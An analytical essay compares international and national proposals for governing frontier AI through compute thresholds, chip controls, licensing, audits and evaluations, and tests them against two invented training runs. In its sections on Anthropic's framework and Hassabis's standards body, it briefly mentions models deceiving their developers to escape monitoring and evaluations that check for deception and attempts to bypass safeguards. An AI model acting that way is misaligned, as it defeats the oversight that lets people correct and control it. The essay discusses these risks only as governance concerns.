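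The version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI keeps the thresholds of 10^22 FLOP, 10^24 FLOP and 16 chips. It omits the appendices containing the treaty articles, including the limit on post-training. It adds a reference to a late-2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) covers all fifteen articles and keeps the same numbers, including the limit on post-training.

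### Why the thresholds are so low

A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Companies had passed that size well before the draft appeared. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI does not think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, so it has to explain why it would ban much smaller ones.

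Its main argument is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's error in predicting text falls as training compute grows, but a lower error does not show whether the model can design a weapon or improve its own successor. The predictions also hold only if algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

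MIRI also thinks AI could soon reach dangerous capabilities. AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models could substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI has said it plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If governments wait for clearer evidence and someone trains a dangerous model in the meantime, they will have to control how people use that model as well as what people train next. Scher and colleagues expect that to require much more invasive measures.

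MIRI also estimates a delay of one to two years before any agreement takes effect. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and suspects the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match the ability that takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. That range includes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, so the ban would start close to those models' level of ability.

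These arguments support a low threshold, but not 10^24 FLOP specifically. Someone who gave enough weight to the uncertainty could argue for 10^23. MIRI admits it is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the algorithms available when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP is not enough with whatever algorithms illicit research produces later.

The first bet looks fairly safe for now, since a run 500 times larger has not produced a superintelligence. As with Aguirre's cap, better algorithms would shrink the margin. If algorithms became three times more efficient every year, a developer could match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP in less than six years. A single breakthrough could also shrink the margin suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.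 A halt that lasts for decades therefore depends on the research ban at least as much as on the compute thresholds.

One reader pointed out that existing laws set much higher thresholds, at 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, and warned that policymakers might dismiss 10^24 as outside the range of acceptable policy. The reader suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political reasons, and one of the authors replied that they had hoped to add the safety analysis. The gap is wider still because the EU's threshold triggers duties rather than a ban.

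There are precedents for setting a limit below what already exists. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The draft by Scher and colleagues is less strict in this respect, since it doesn't require anyone to delete a model.

### Are 16 chips too few?

Another reader accepted limiting unmonitored clusters but thought 16 chips was too low. Sixteen H100s at 50 per cent utilisation perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years, to match the largest known training run, which is longer than any ban will last. The reader argued that, since current models have not caused a catastrophe, keeping small clusters about 50 years away from the frontier would be enough. If better algorithms made training ten times cheaper, 16 chips would need 198 years and 64 chips about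 50, so the reader proposed a limit of 64.

One author replied that the reader and the draft were mostly concerned with different thresholds. The reader wanted to keep unmonitored clusters from training models that match today's largest, while the draft is meant to keep them from reaching 10^24 FLOP. The author also suggested calculating training times with the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves every one.

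| Compute to be kept out of reach | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts in the draft) | 14 days | 3.6 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban in the draft) | 4 years | 1 year |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known run) | 1,980 years | 495 years |

At the 8-bit speed, 16 chips would take two years to reach the ban threshold, which is MIRI's figure, and 64 chips would take six months. Two years would be longer than any training run so far, so MIRI hopes someone would notice. A six-month run is much more practical. The reply therefore works if 10^24 FLOP is the right threshold for the ban. If governments chose a higher one, they could raise the chip limit in proportion. For example, a ban at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would allow unmonitored clusters of 8,000 H100s with the same four-year delay.

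The reader's assumption about algorithms is harder to defend. It allows for only one tenfold improvement in the whole period, but at the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, an improvement of that size takes about two years. That assumption would be reasonable only if the research ban worked very well. However, a second reader noted that 16 chips do not have enough memory for a frontier training run, no matter how long it runs.

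Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many and partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They say the technical body might have to lower the limit to 8, even though MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16. MIRI compares a cluster of 16 to a well-funded university lab's, so the limit would affect academics long before it affected hobbyists.

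### The Pause Button and an earlier two-threshold rule

The "Pause Button" proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, ten times that of MIRI's ban. It mainly regulates chips and the people who hold them, combining limits built into the hardware with tracking of chips and their users through the supply chain, export controls and licences. Sixteen H100s would need about 40 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator using this threshold could ignore considerably larger clusters than one using MIRI's.

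The main practical question is whether mechanisms built into chips can police their use, which would reduce the need for inspectors to visit data centres and read developers' code. Scher and colleagues would welcome such mechanisms but don't think they are ready. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable government cheating in secret. Manufacturers would then have to produce new chips or retrofit old ones. Until then, Scher and colleagues see physical access as the only feasible option short of destroying the chips.

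An earlier rule, posted on an online forum for alignment researchers, has the same basic two-threshold structure as MIRI's draft. Inspectors must oversee any run above the lower "Frontier" threshold, and a fixed share of the run's computing budget goes to their work. They can pause the run whenever they see the model becoming dangerous relative to the precautions in place, and the developer can appeal. The rule bans runs above the higher "Horizon" threshold unless every country's representative agrees and the developer convinces a supermajority of an international expert board that its safety mechanisms are adequate.

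Unlike MIRI's draft, this scheme could in principle allow a general-purpose model of any size if its safety case were exceptionally good, although one country's refusal would be enough to stop it. The thresholds also move differently from those in MIRI's draft. They rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause doesn't bring a sudden jump in capabilities, and the board can lower them quickly when someone discovers a more efficient way to train.

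The earlier rule also counts compute much more strictly. The total includes all compute that went into the model since September 2021, including the training of any base model and of any model that generated training data. A small round of post-training on DeepSeek-R1 would therefore start at more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas MIRI's draft counts only the new training. This prevents developers from staying under the thresholds by splitting a large run into small ones, but the bookkeeping could be very difficult. Anyone who trains on recent web pages would have to work out which of them a chatbot wrote. The rule gives no numbers for its thresholds and leaves licensing, chip tracking and verification to later work, so it is closer to a design for the top two levels than to a complete scheme.

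### The two invented runs

Run A uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times what the draft agreement allows. The company could not train its model, whatever precautions it offered, and an exception is very unlikely because the model is general and autonomous. It could train an existing model further, but only with 10^23 FLOP, a three-hundredth of the compute it had planned to use. Its 10,000 H100-equivalents would be monitored from the first day, and it could then use them to run older models. Run A is also three times the Pause Button's threshold. The outcome under the earlier two-threshold rule depends on numbers that nobody has set.

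Run B uses 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the banned amount and ten times the level at which monitoring begins. Under Aguirre's tiers and ControlAI's licences, the university group has to do almost nothing before training. Under MIRI's draft, it must submit its code and data for review and wait for an American and a Chinese inspector to approve the run in writing. It can use only training techniques on the approved list, which may exclude what it wants to study. Its 64 H100s are four times the limit for an unmonitored cluster, so it would probably have to move them to a declared facility and use them remotely.

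The group could avoid the duties on chip holders by cutting its cluster to 16 H100s and training for about five months. It would still need approval, because the rules on training apply wherever the run takes place. Run B is one hundredth the size of the Pause Button's threshold, so that proposal would not restrict it.

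## Schemes in which national regulators act and an international body checks them

Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors read a developer's code before a mid-sized training run can start. Many governments would resist this, because inspectors who check for safety could also learn trade secrets. Other proposals keep foreign officials further from the laboratory by having developers answer to their own country's regulator and the country answer to an international body.

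Civil aviation works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes copying this arrangement for AI. Belfield would give the international body more power, including auditors who may eventually enter data centres. Scholefield and colleagues would rely on a network of AI safety institutes.

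| Proposal | Trigger | Duties of developers and data centres | Duties of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP for models, 1,000 chips for data centres | Licences for models, companies and data centres | Enforce the standards, earn a certificate, restrict trade with uncertified states |
| Belfield | 10^26 FLOP, meant to rise | Notice of large runs, later risk assessment and perhaps pre-approval; security; usage reports; approval before release | Meet the agency's standards, accept monitoring, deny advanced chips to states that fail |
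| Scholefield and colleagues | One threshold, which the institutes set and revise | Audits of the model, security and governance; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Enforce the pause, make cloud companies report, accept verification |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own regulators) and leave those regulators to oversee individual companies and models. To be certified, a jurisdiction would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it can enforce them.

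The standards could require three licences, much like ControlAI's. The first is for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The developer describes the training procedure, data and hardware in advance, and the company or an outside assessor evaluates the risks. The regulator then controls access to the finished model. The second licence is for companies, which must show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past. The third is for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Their operators must account for the advanced chips they buy, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

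Certified states would enforce the system by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of the certificate. Normally some state has to volunteer to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the burden to others. If every member's law already contains the restrictions, punishment is the default, and states have to organise to prevent it. However, this version is harder to launch and could collapse if one large market left.

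Some evidence suggests that trade penalties work. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties have mostly failed to achieve their aims and that those enforced through trade or finance do best. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. By its measure, 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This shows that countries changed their rules, but not that they reduced money laundering. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but better aircraft must explain much of the improvement.

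AI is harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane. If engineers use a chatbot from an uncertified country to design a pump, a customs officer inspecting the pump cannot tell. Trager and colleagues accept that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to adapt. The threat of trade restrictions is also weakest against the countries that matter most. A small country needs access to the American market, but if the United States lost its certificate, few countries could realistically refuse everything made with American AI.

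The argument about secrecy is stronger. National regulators would act as a "firewall" between their companies and the international staff, so a country with leading developers would have less reason to fear espionage. The international body would still need some information. To decide how many FLOP should trigger a licence, for example, it needs to know how efficient the best algorithms are. It could estimate this from models' compute and test scores without seeing the algorithms. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why it is needed, although other states might then be reluctant to adopt it.

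A country that cannot afford a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, with the country itself handling the penalties. The scheme excludes military AI. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to arise first in the private sector, and thought an agreement on military systems would take much longer.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield starts with national rules for the few companies that train models above 10^26 FLOP. He also wants the largest data centres to submit anonymised usage reports. Before a model's release, the regulator could demand more tests, better safeguards or further training, and refuse permission if the results were still poor. If a company rejected oversight, governments could stop it from acquiring enough advanced chips for a frontier training run.

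An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules and check compliance. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would both promote the technology and keep it safe. Belfield says his agency would monitor companies and facilities, while the organisation Trager and colleagues propose would monitor governments. He calls this a difference of degree, since his agency would also depend on national regulators.

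The agency would start with light checks, confirming that companies had published the safety policies they promised and were following them. It would audit data centres last. The nuclear agency agreed its model rules for inspections only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. Belfield takes the delay as a reason for patience, but it could equally be a reason for worry when training compute is growing so fast.

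His second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with safeguards. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless the agency had found its regulation compliant. A state could regain access by improving its rules.

Belfield thinks chips provide unusually good leverage. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The agreement could work with just the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling helps a buyer only briefly, because newer chips soon outperform older ones. The rules also would not affect most of the chip industry, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced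 AI chip.

The proposal builds up to the agreement in steps. Chipmakers and large buyers would first record who owns each advanced chip, and a registry could begin with reports from six companies. Each holder would then be responsible for passing its chips to a legitimate buyer. Chips made later could confirm their location or stop working unless they regularly received permission. Members would use access to chips to enforce the agency's standards only after these steps. Governments could therefore take the first steps to support their existing export controls and decide about the agency later.

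Belfield discusses several objections to the agreement. It gives states a motive to smuggle chips or make their own. It also divides the world into countries that may have chips freely and countries that must ask for them, which could offend large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China may also see it as hostile. He replies that American export controls already create these problems, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips.

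However, Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could keep its members from undercutting one another, but it would have no auditors in China, the country whose AI development worries many of them most. The design also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing huge amounts of compute. He says the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers could train across many scattered sites.

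### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty they call "conditional" because development continues unless the AI safety institutes judge that its risks have become unacceptable. *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, a summary by the Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, lists loss of control as one of the risks that could trigger a pause.

The treaty has one compute threshold, which Scholefield and colleagues leave to the institutes to set. The institutes would also revise it and could add other measures. Above the threshold, an institute or another public body tests the model at agreed intervals during development, with access to at least some of its internal workings. That body may also ask for a safety case. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and governance. The governance audit covers procedures for managing risk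 and "safety culture", a nuclear industry term for whether an organisation really puts safety first. Nuclear inspectors assess this by reading documents and interviewing staff.

If an institute finds the risk unacceptable, the state must make the developer pause. States must also require cloud companies to check their customers and report how much compute they use. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it has no exemption for an international laboratory, though several other proposals do. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for instance, would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP.

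The case for the treaty is that each of its main parts already exists somewhere. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and auditors routinely check security and governance in other dangerous industries. Scholefield and colleagues argue that governments could begin these audits and customer checks while researchers improve the tests.

The treaty's weak point is who decides on a pause. Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to accept one another's results. American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's models, knowing that a pause would give the other country the lead. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, although five organisations together did similar work. The treaty does not say what happens if two institutes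 disagree about similar models.

A reader of the summary doubted that the leading states would accept the costs, and compared the problem to getting large polluters to agree to meaningful cuts in carbon emissions. The treaty can be effective only if both the United States and China take part, so President Trump's opposition to global regulation makes this objection hard to dismiss.

### Does one flexible threshold age better than many fixed tiers?

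Fixed compute thresholds have become outdated quickly. Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP in 2023 to cover the frontier, but dozens of models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Bilge's draft bans training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used, and Grok 4 has since used 20 times that limit. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would move up a level about every 17 months in a scheme with tiers a factor of ten apart, like the top two in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 table.

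A single threshold has the same problem if nobody revises it, and its two purposes require revising it in opposite directions. If the institutes start with 10^25 FLOP, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years to keep covering only the largest runs. To keep covering models as capable as those they started with, they would instead have to lower it to about 10^24, given the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that MIRI cites. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 225.

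Two tiers, with a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for audits, could handle this better than one. The conditional treaty can get a similar result by setting its threshold low and requiring little of developers for most models above it. But in practice the institutes would then sort models into tiers case by case, and developers could not look up in advance what they would have to do.

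How often a scheme revises its thresholds probably matters more than how many it has. Heim and Koessler think a threshold might need revision every couple of months, whereas one of the treaties that Scholefield and colleagues review provides for a meeting at least once a year. A tiered scheme can delegate revisions to officials. MIRI's draft has several thresholds and already lets its technical body change them.

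The flexible design has a clearer advantage in setting the duties themselves. The Future of Life Institute's demand for a formal proof at ASL-4 is fixed, even if no one can ever meet it. If a treaty leaves the choice of tests to experts, they can replace a bad test with a better one without a new negotiation. However, violations become harder to prove. Aguirre made his top limit a plain number because two rival governments can agree that a run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but may never agree on whether its risk was "unacceptable".

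### The American export draft of March 2026

In early 2026, the United States considered its own tiers for chip exports. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, citing Bloomberg, described a draft that would have required American approval for nearly all exports of advanced AI chips. Shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a simplified review. Buyers of larger quantities would need clearance before applying for a licence, and might have to disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors. If one company wanted 200,000 chips in one country, that country's government would have to negotiate with Washington, offer security assurances and commit to investing in American AI infrastructure.

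CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* describes a document, seen by Reuters, with somewhat different terms. Under those terms, even firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments. For 200,000 chips or more, the conditions were investment in American data centres or security guarantees.

The draft went to other agencies for comment in late February, and the Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March. An official said the rule had only ever been a draft. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. The department had also ruled out returning to the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, and called that rule "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits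 for global AI chip*).

A narrower rule followed. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it would increase scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also extends licensing to exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. Licensing now depends mainly on the destination and the customer, and the rule does not include the draft's tiers based on cluster size.

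These rules support part of Belfield's argument, since the United States treats access to chips as leverage and was at least willing to consider attaching inspections to it. But it asked for investment and security assurances, and the reported terms did not require a buyer's country to regulate AI developers. The November rule also points to two weaknesses in the chip agreement. First, a company in a country without chips can rent them elsewhere, so an import ban is not enough. Second, Belfield wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small, but the government justified the new licences for five countries by citing the risk that chips would be diverted.

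### The two invented runs

| Scheme | Run A (3 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents) | Run B (10^23 FLOP on 64 H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | All three licences | No licence |
| Belfield | Below the threshold for notice and risk assessment; tests before release | No notice; possibly tests before release |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits and a possible pause if the institutes set the threshold below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably no audits; a cloud provider would report its usage |
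| March 2026 export draft, for a site outside the United States | Clearance before a licence application | Simplified review |

Rules that rely on compute alone can miss runs like Run A. Aguirre would require approval before training because of what the model can do. Under Belfield's rules, the company could start without telling anyone, because the run uses less than a third of 10^26 FLOP. His scheme also tests smaller models before release, but those tests come too late to prevent a theft during training.

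Run A is 30 times the certification scheme's threshold, so the scheme covers it. If the company's country lost its certificate, the company could have trouble buying chips and selling its model abroad, even if the company itself had followed every rule. A defence ministry that trained the same model for military use would not need a licence. Under the conditional treaty, the ministry would ideally face the same audits as the company.

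Run B is a tenth of the size that requires a licence under Trager and colleagues' standards, and the group's 64 chips are far below the limit for data centres. Belfield wants small-scale computing mostly left alone, though his diagram of the rules shows that smaller models would also be tested before release. The conditional treaty would cover Run B only if the institutes chose a threshold near the bottom of the range used in other proposals.

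The exact speed of a GB300 hardly matters under the export draft, because even if each one did the work of five H100s, Run A would need 2,000 of them, enough for the middle level. Under the rule that took effect in November, size matters much less than location and ownership. Run B's supplier would probably need an American licence for the 64 chips if the university were in Brazil. If Run A's developer were a qualifying American company, it could put 10,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence, as long as the exporter reported the sale.

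## Proposals that regulate a few large developers and license no one

Trager and colleagues would require developers to get a licence for each large model, and Belfield would at least require approval before release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, have proposed simpler rules with two levels. Only the few developers at the frontier would have duties, and nobody would need permission to train a model. The EU already regulates general-purpose models without requiring licences to train them, although its law also covers much smaller developers.

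### The case for two levels

The case for regulating only a few large developers starts with how few companies can build frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, counts five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. If only those companies can build systems that could cause a catastrophe, rules for them cover most of the danger, and middle regulatory tiers would mainly create paperwork for developers who pose little risk.

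Licensing also requires knowledge that regulators lack, because an official who approves a training run has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. MIRI agrees that regulators cannot do this and concludes that governments should ban large runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the main job of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce the uncertainty. A licence written today would fix requirements based on guesses, but if developers have to test their models and publish the results, governments can learn what the risks are and pass stricter rules later.

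Lighter rules are also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills up to June 2026 with the EU's AI Act. The most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This is good evidence about which bills can pass but weaker evidence about safety, because a law that mirrors existing practice may change little.

The whole case assumes that dangerous models will stay expensive. If a small company can train one, it faces no duties at all.

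### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published its framework in June 2026 and wrote it mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

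The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A covered developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify each year that it has done so. It must also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It must report critical incidents to the agency within 15 days. These include the theft of a model's weights and cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

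Within six months of the law's enactment, the developer must also hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator reads the unredacted risk report, works with the most capable models and publishes a review noting any disagreements. Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry does not exist and that companies may seek out lenient evaluators. It suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggests licensing evaluators, who would be the only people in the framework to need a licence.

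Anthropic offers several options for stopping a dangerous model. The agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One proposed safeguard would let the agency act only if the required reports or evaluations were missing or inadequate, or if the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk, so a lenient evaluator could keep it from stopping a dangerous model.

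Under Anthropic's framework, a developer can release a model unless the government intervenes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspections of aircraft, as The Decoder reports, but the aviation rules are stricter because an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified the design. OpenAI's plan is even weaker than Anthropic's, since its evaluator cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

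### The draft bill of October 2026

In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft bill based on the framework. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises its terms for suspending a model:

- The model must threaten to kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or to do over $1 billion in damage, and the danger must be both foreseeable and imminent.
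- The source of the danger must be a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a developer's loss of control over the model.
- An evaluator who finds such a risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
- Only the Commerce Department can seek a suspension, and only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., can order one.

These terms are narrower than the framework's, under which a missing risk report could be enough for the agency to seek a ban on further releases. The draft lets the government block a model only when catastrophe is imminent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading companies so far has caused damage on that scale. The government could act on a foreseeable risk, before any damage occurred, but it would have to persuade a judge that the damage was close.

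Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. For example, export restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Under the draft, Commerce would be the only department that could suspend a model, and it would need a judge's approval.

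The same episode also supports Anthropic's side. If officials can take a product off the market for nearly three weeks without going to court, they can also do it for bad reasons. CNA notes that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the company had particular reason to worry about how officials might use that power. It also had a commercial interest in making suspensions difficult.

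Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. Other safety advocates were angrier, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft's provisions on state law, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although in June Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws without a rigorous federal replacement.

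Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes this reply and rejects it, arguing that lawmakers will treat a company's draft as its opening request and may bargain down from there.

### Hassabis's standards body

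In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board.

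The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would share the model for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The reviewers would test for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, attempts to bypass safeguards, and signs of deception. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually add tests that developers had not seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

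Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the American market. Developers would still need no permission to train, but the review would then work much like a licence to sell, making it stricter than Anthropic's framework, which lets a model go on sale without passing any test. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running within months.

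The proposal would exempt models below the benchmark scores, including those from start-ups and universities, but it would cover a start-up of any size whose model reached them. This avoids the main gap in Anthropic's criteria, though a developer may not know whether it has duties until it has finished training.

Both plans have international aims, but neither is an international agreement. Hassabis would apply the rules to foreign models sold in the United States and hopes other countries will build shared standards on them. Amodei and Hassabis both want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Other countries would have little say at first, but the rules could start without a treaty.

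### Should the trigger be the company or the model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on characteristics of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing. American law often takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against compute thresholds concerns SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's much smaller o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also improve with more computing time to answer a question, which a threshold on training compute does not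 measure.

A company's spending is easier to establish than the compute that went into each model. For example, if an AI system discovers a better design and the company uses that design to train a small model, lawmakers would have to decide whether the first system's training counts towards the small model's total. A trigger based on the company avoids that question. It also lets the regulator deal with risks that have little to do with any one model, such as employees sabotaging safety systems or leaking research secrets.

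Anthropic's framework has part of this benefit. Once a developer is regulated, its risk report must cover all the models it offers to customers, even small but capable ones like o1-mini. But the framework keeps the compute threshold alongside a financial test, and it applies only to developers that meet both. A rich company that never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP would be exempt, as would a modest company that did. A trigger based only on spending would cover the first company but not the second.

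Governments can choose a trigger separately from deciding whether to require licences. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach works with either strict or lenient duties, so a government could use a company's spending to decide who needs a training licence.

### The EU's two levels

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models and exempts smaller ones. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

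| Level | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Broad range of tasks, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| Models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The duties above, plus notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity |

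A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in the upper level, but its developer can argue that it is less dangerous than its training compute would indicate. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the upper level because of its abilities or its reach. Officials can therefore make exceptions to the compute threshold in both directions, while Anthropic's criteria do not allow such exceptions for individual developers.

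Nobody needs the European Commission's permission to train or release a model, but the Commission can fine a developer and require it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This power resembles the one in Anthropic's framework, but the EU has no $500 million revenue test. The EU's example shows that a government can impose duties at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP without requiring licences. It is too early to know whether those duties prevent disasters, because the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026.

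### Objections to licensing, and the replies

Critics worry first that licences protect established companies. In a 2025 speech quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. A company with hundreds of lawyers can handle an application more easily than a new rival, and may also help write the rules.

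Supporters of tiered licences can reply, as the Future of Life Institute does, that small developers would not need a licence. This works well for ControlAI's training licence, which starts at 10^25 FLOP, because anyone training at that scale already has tens of millions of dollars to spend. But it is a poor defence of MIRI's draft, under which a university group would need two governments' consent. Rules without licences can also favour incumbents. For example, Hassabis's standards body would depend on the frontier companies for money and, at first, for help in writing its tests.

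A second objection is that licensing concentrates power. Officials could favour political allies or punish critics when deciding who may train the most capable models. Anthropic's safeguards against this include court approval and equal treatment of models with equivalent capabilities. To address the problem under licensing, Aguirre proposes letting several authorities share control over large clusters.

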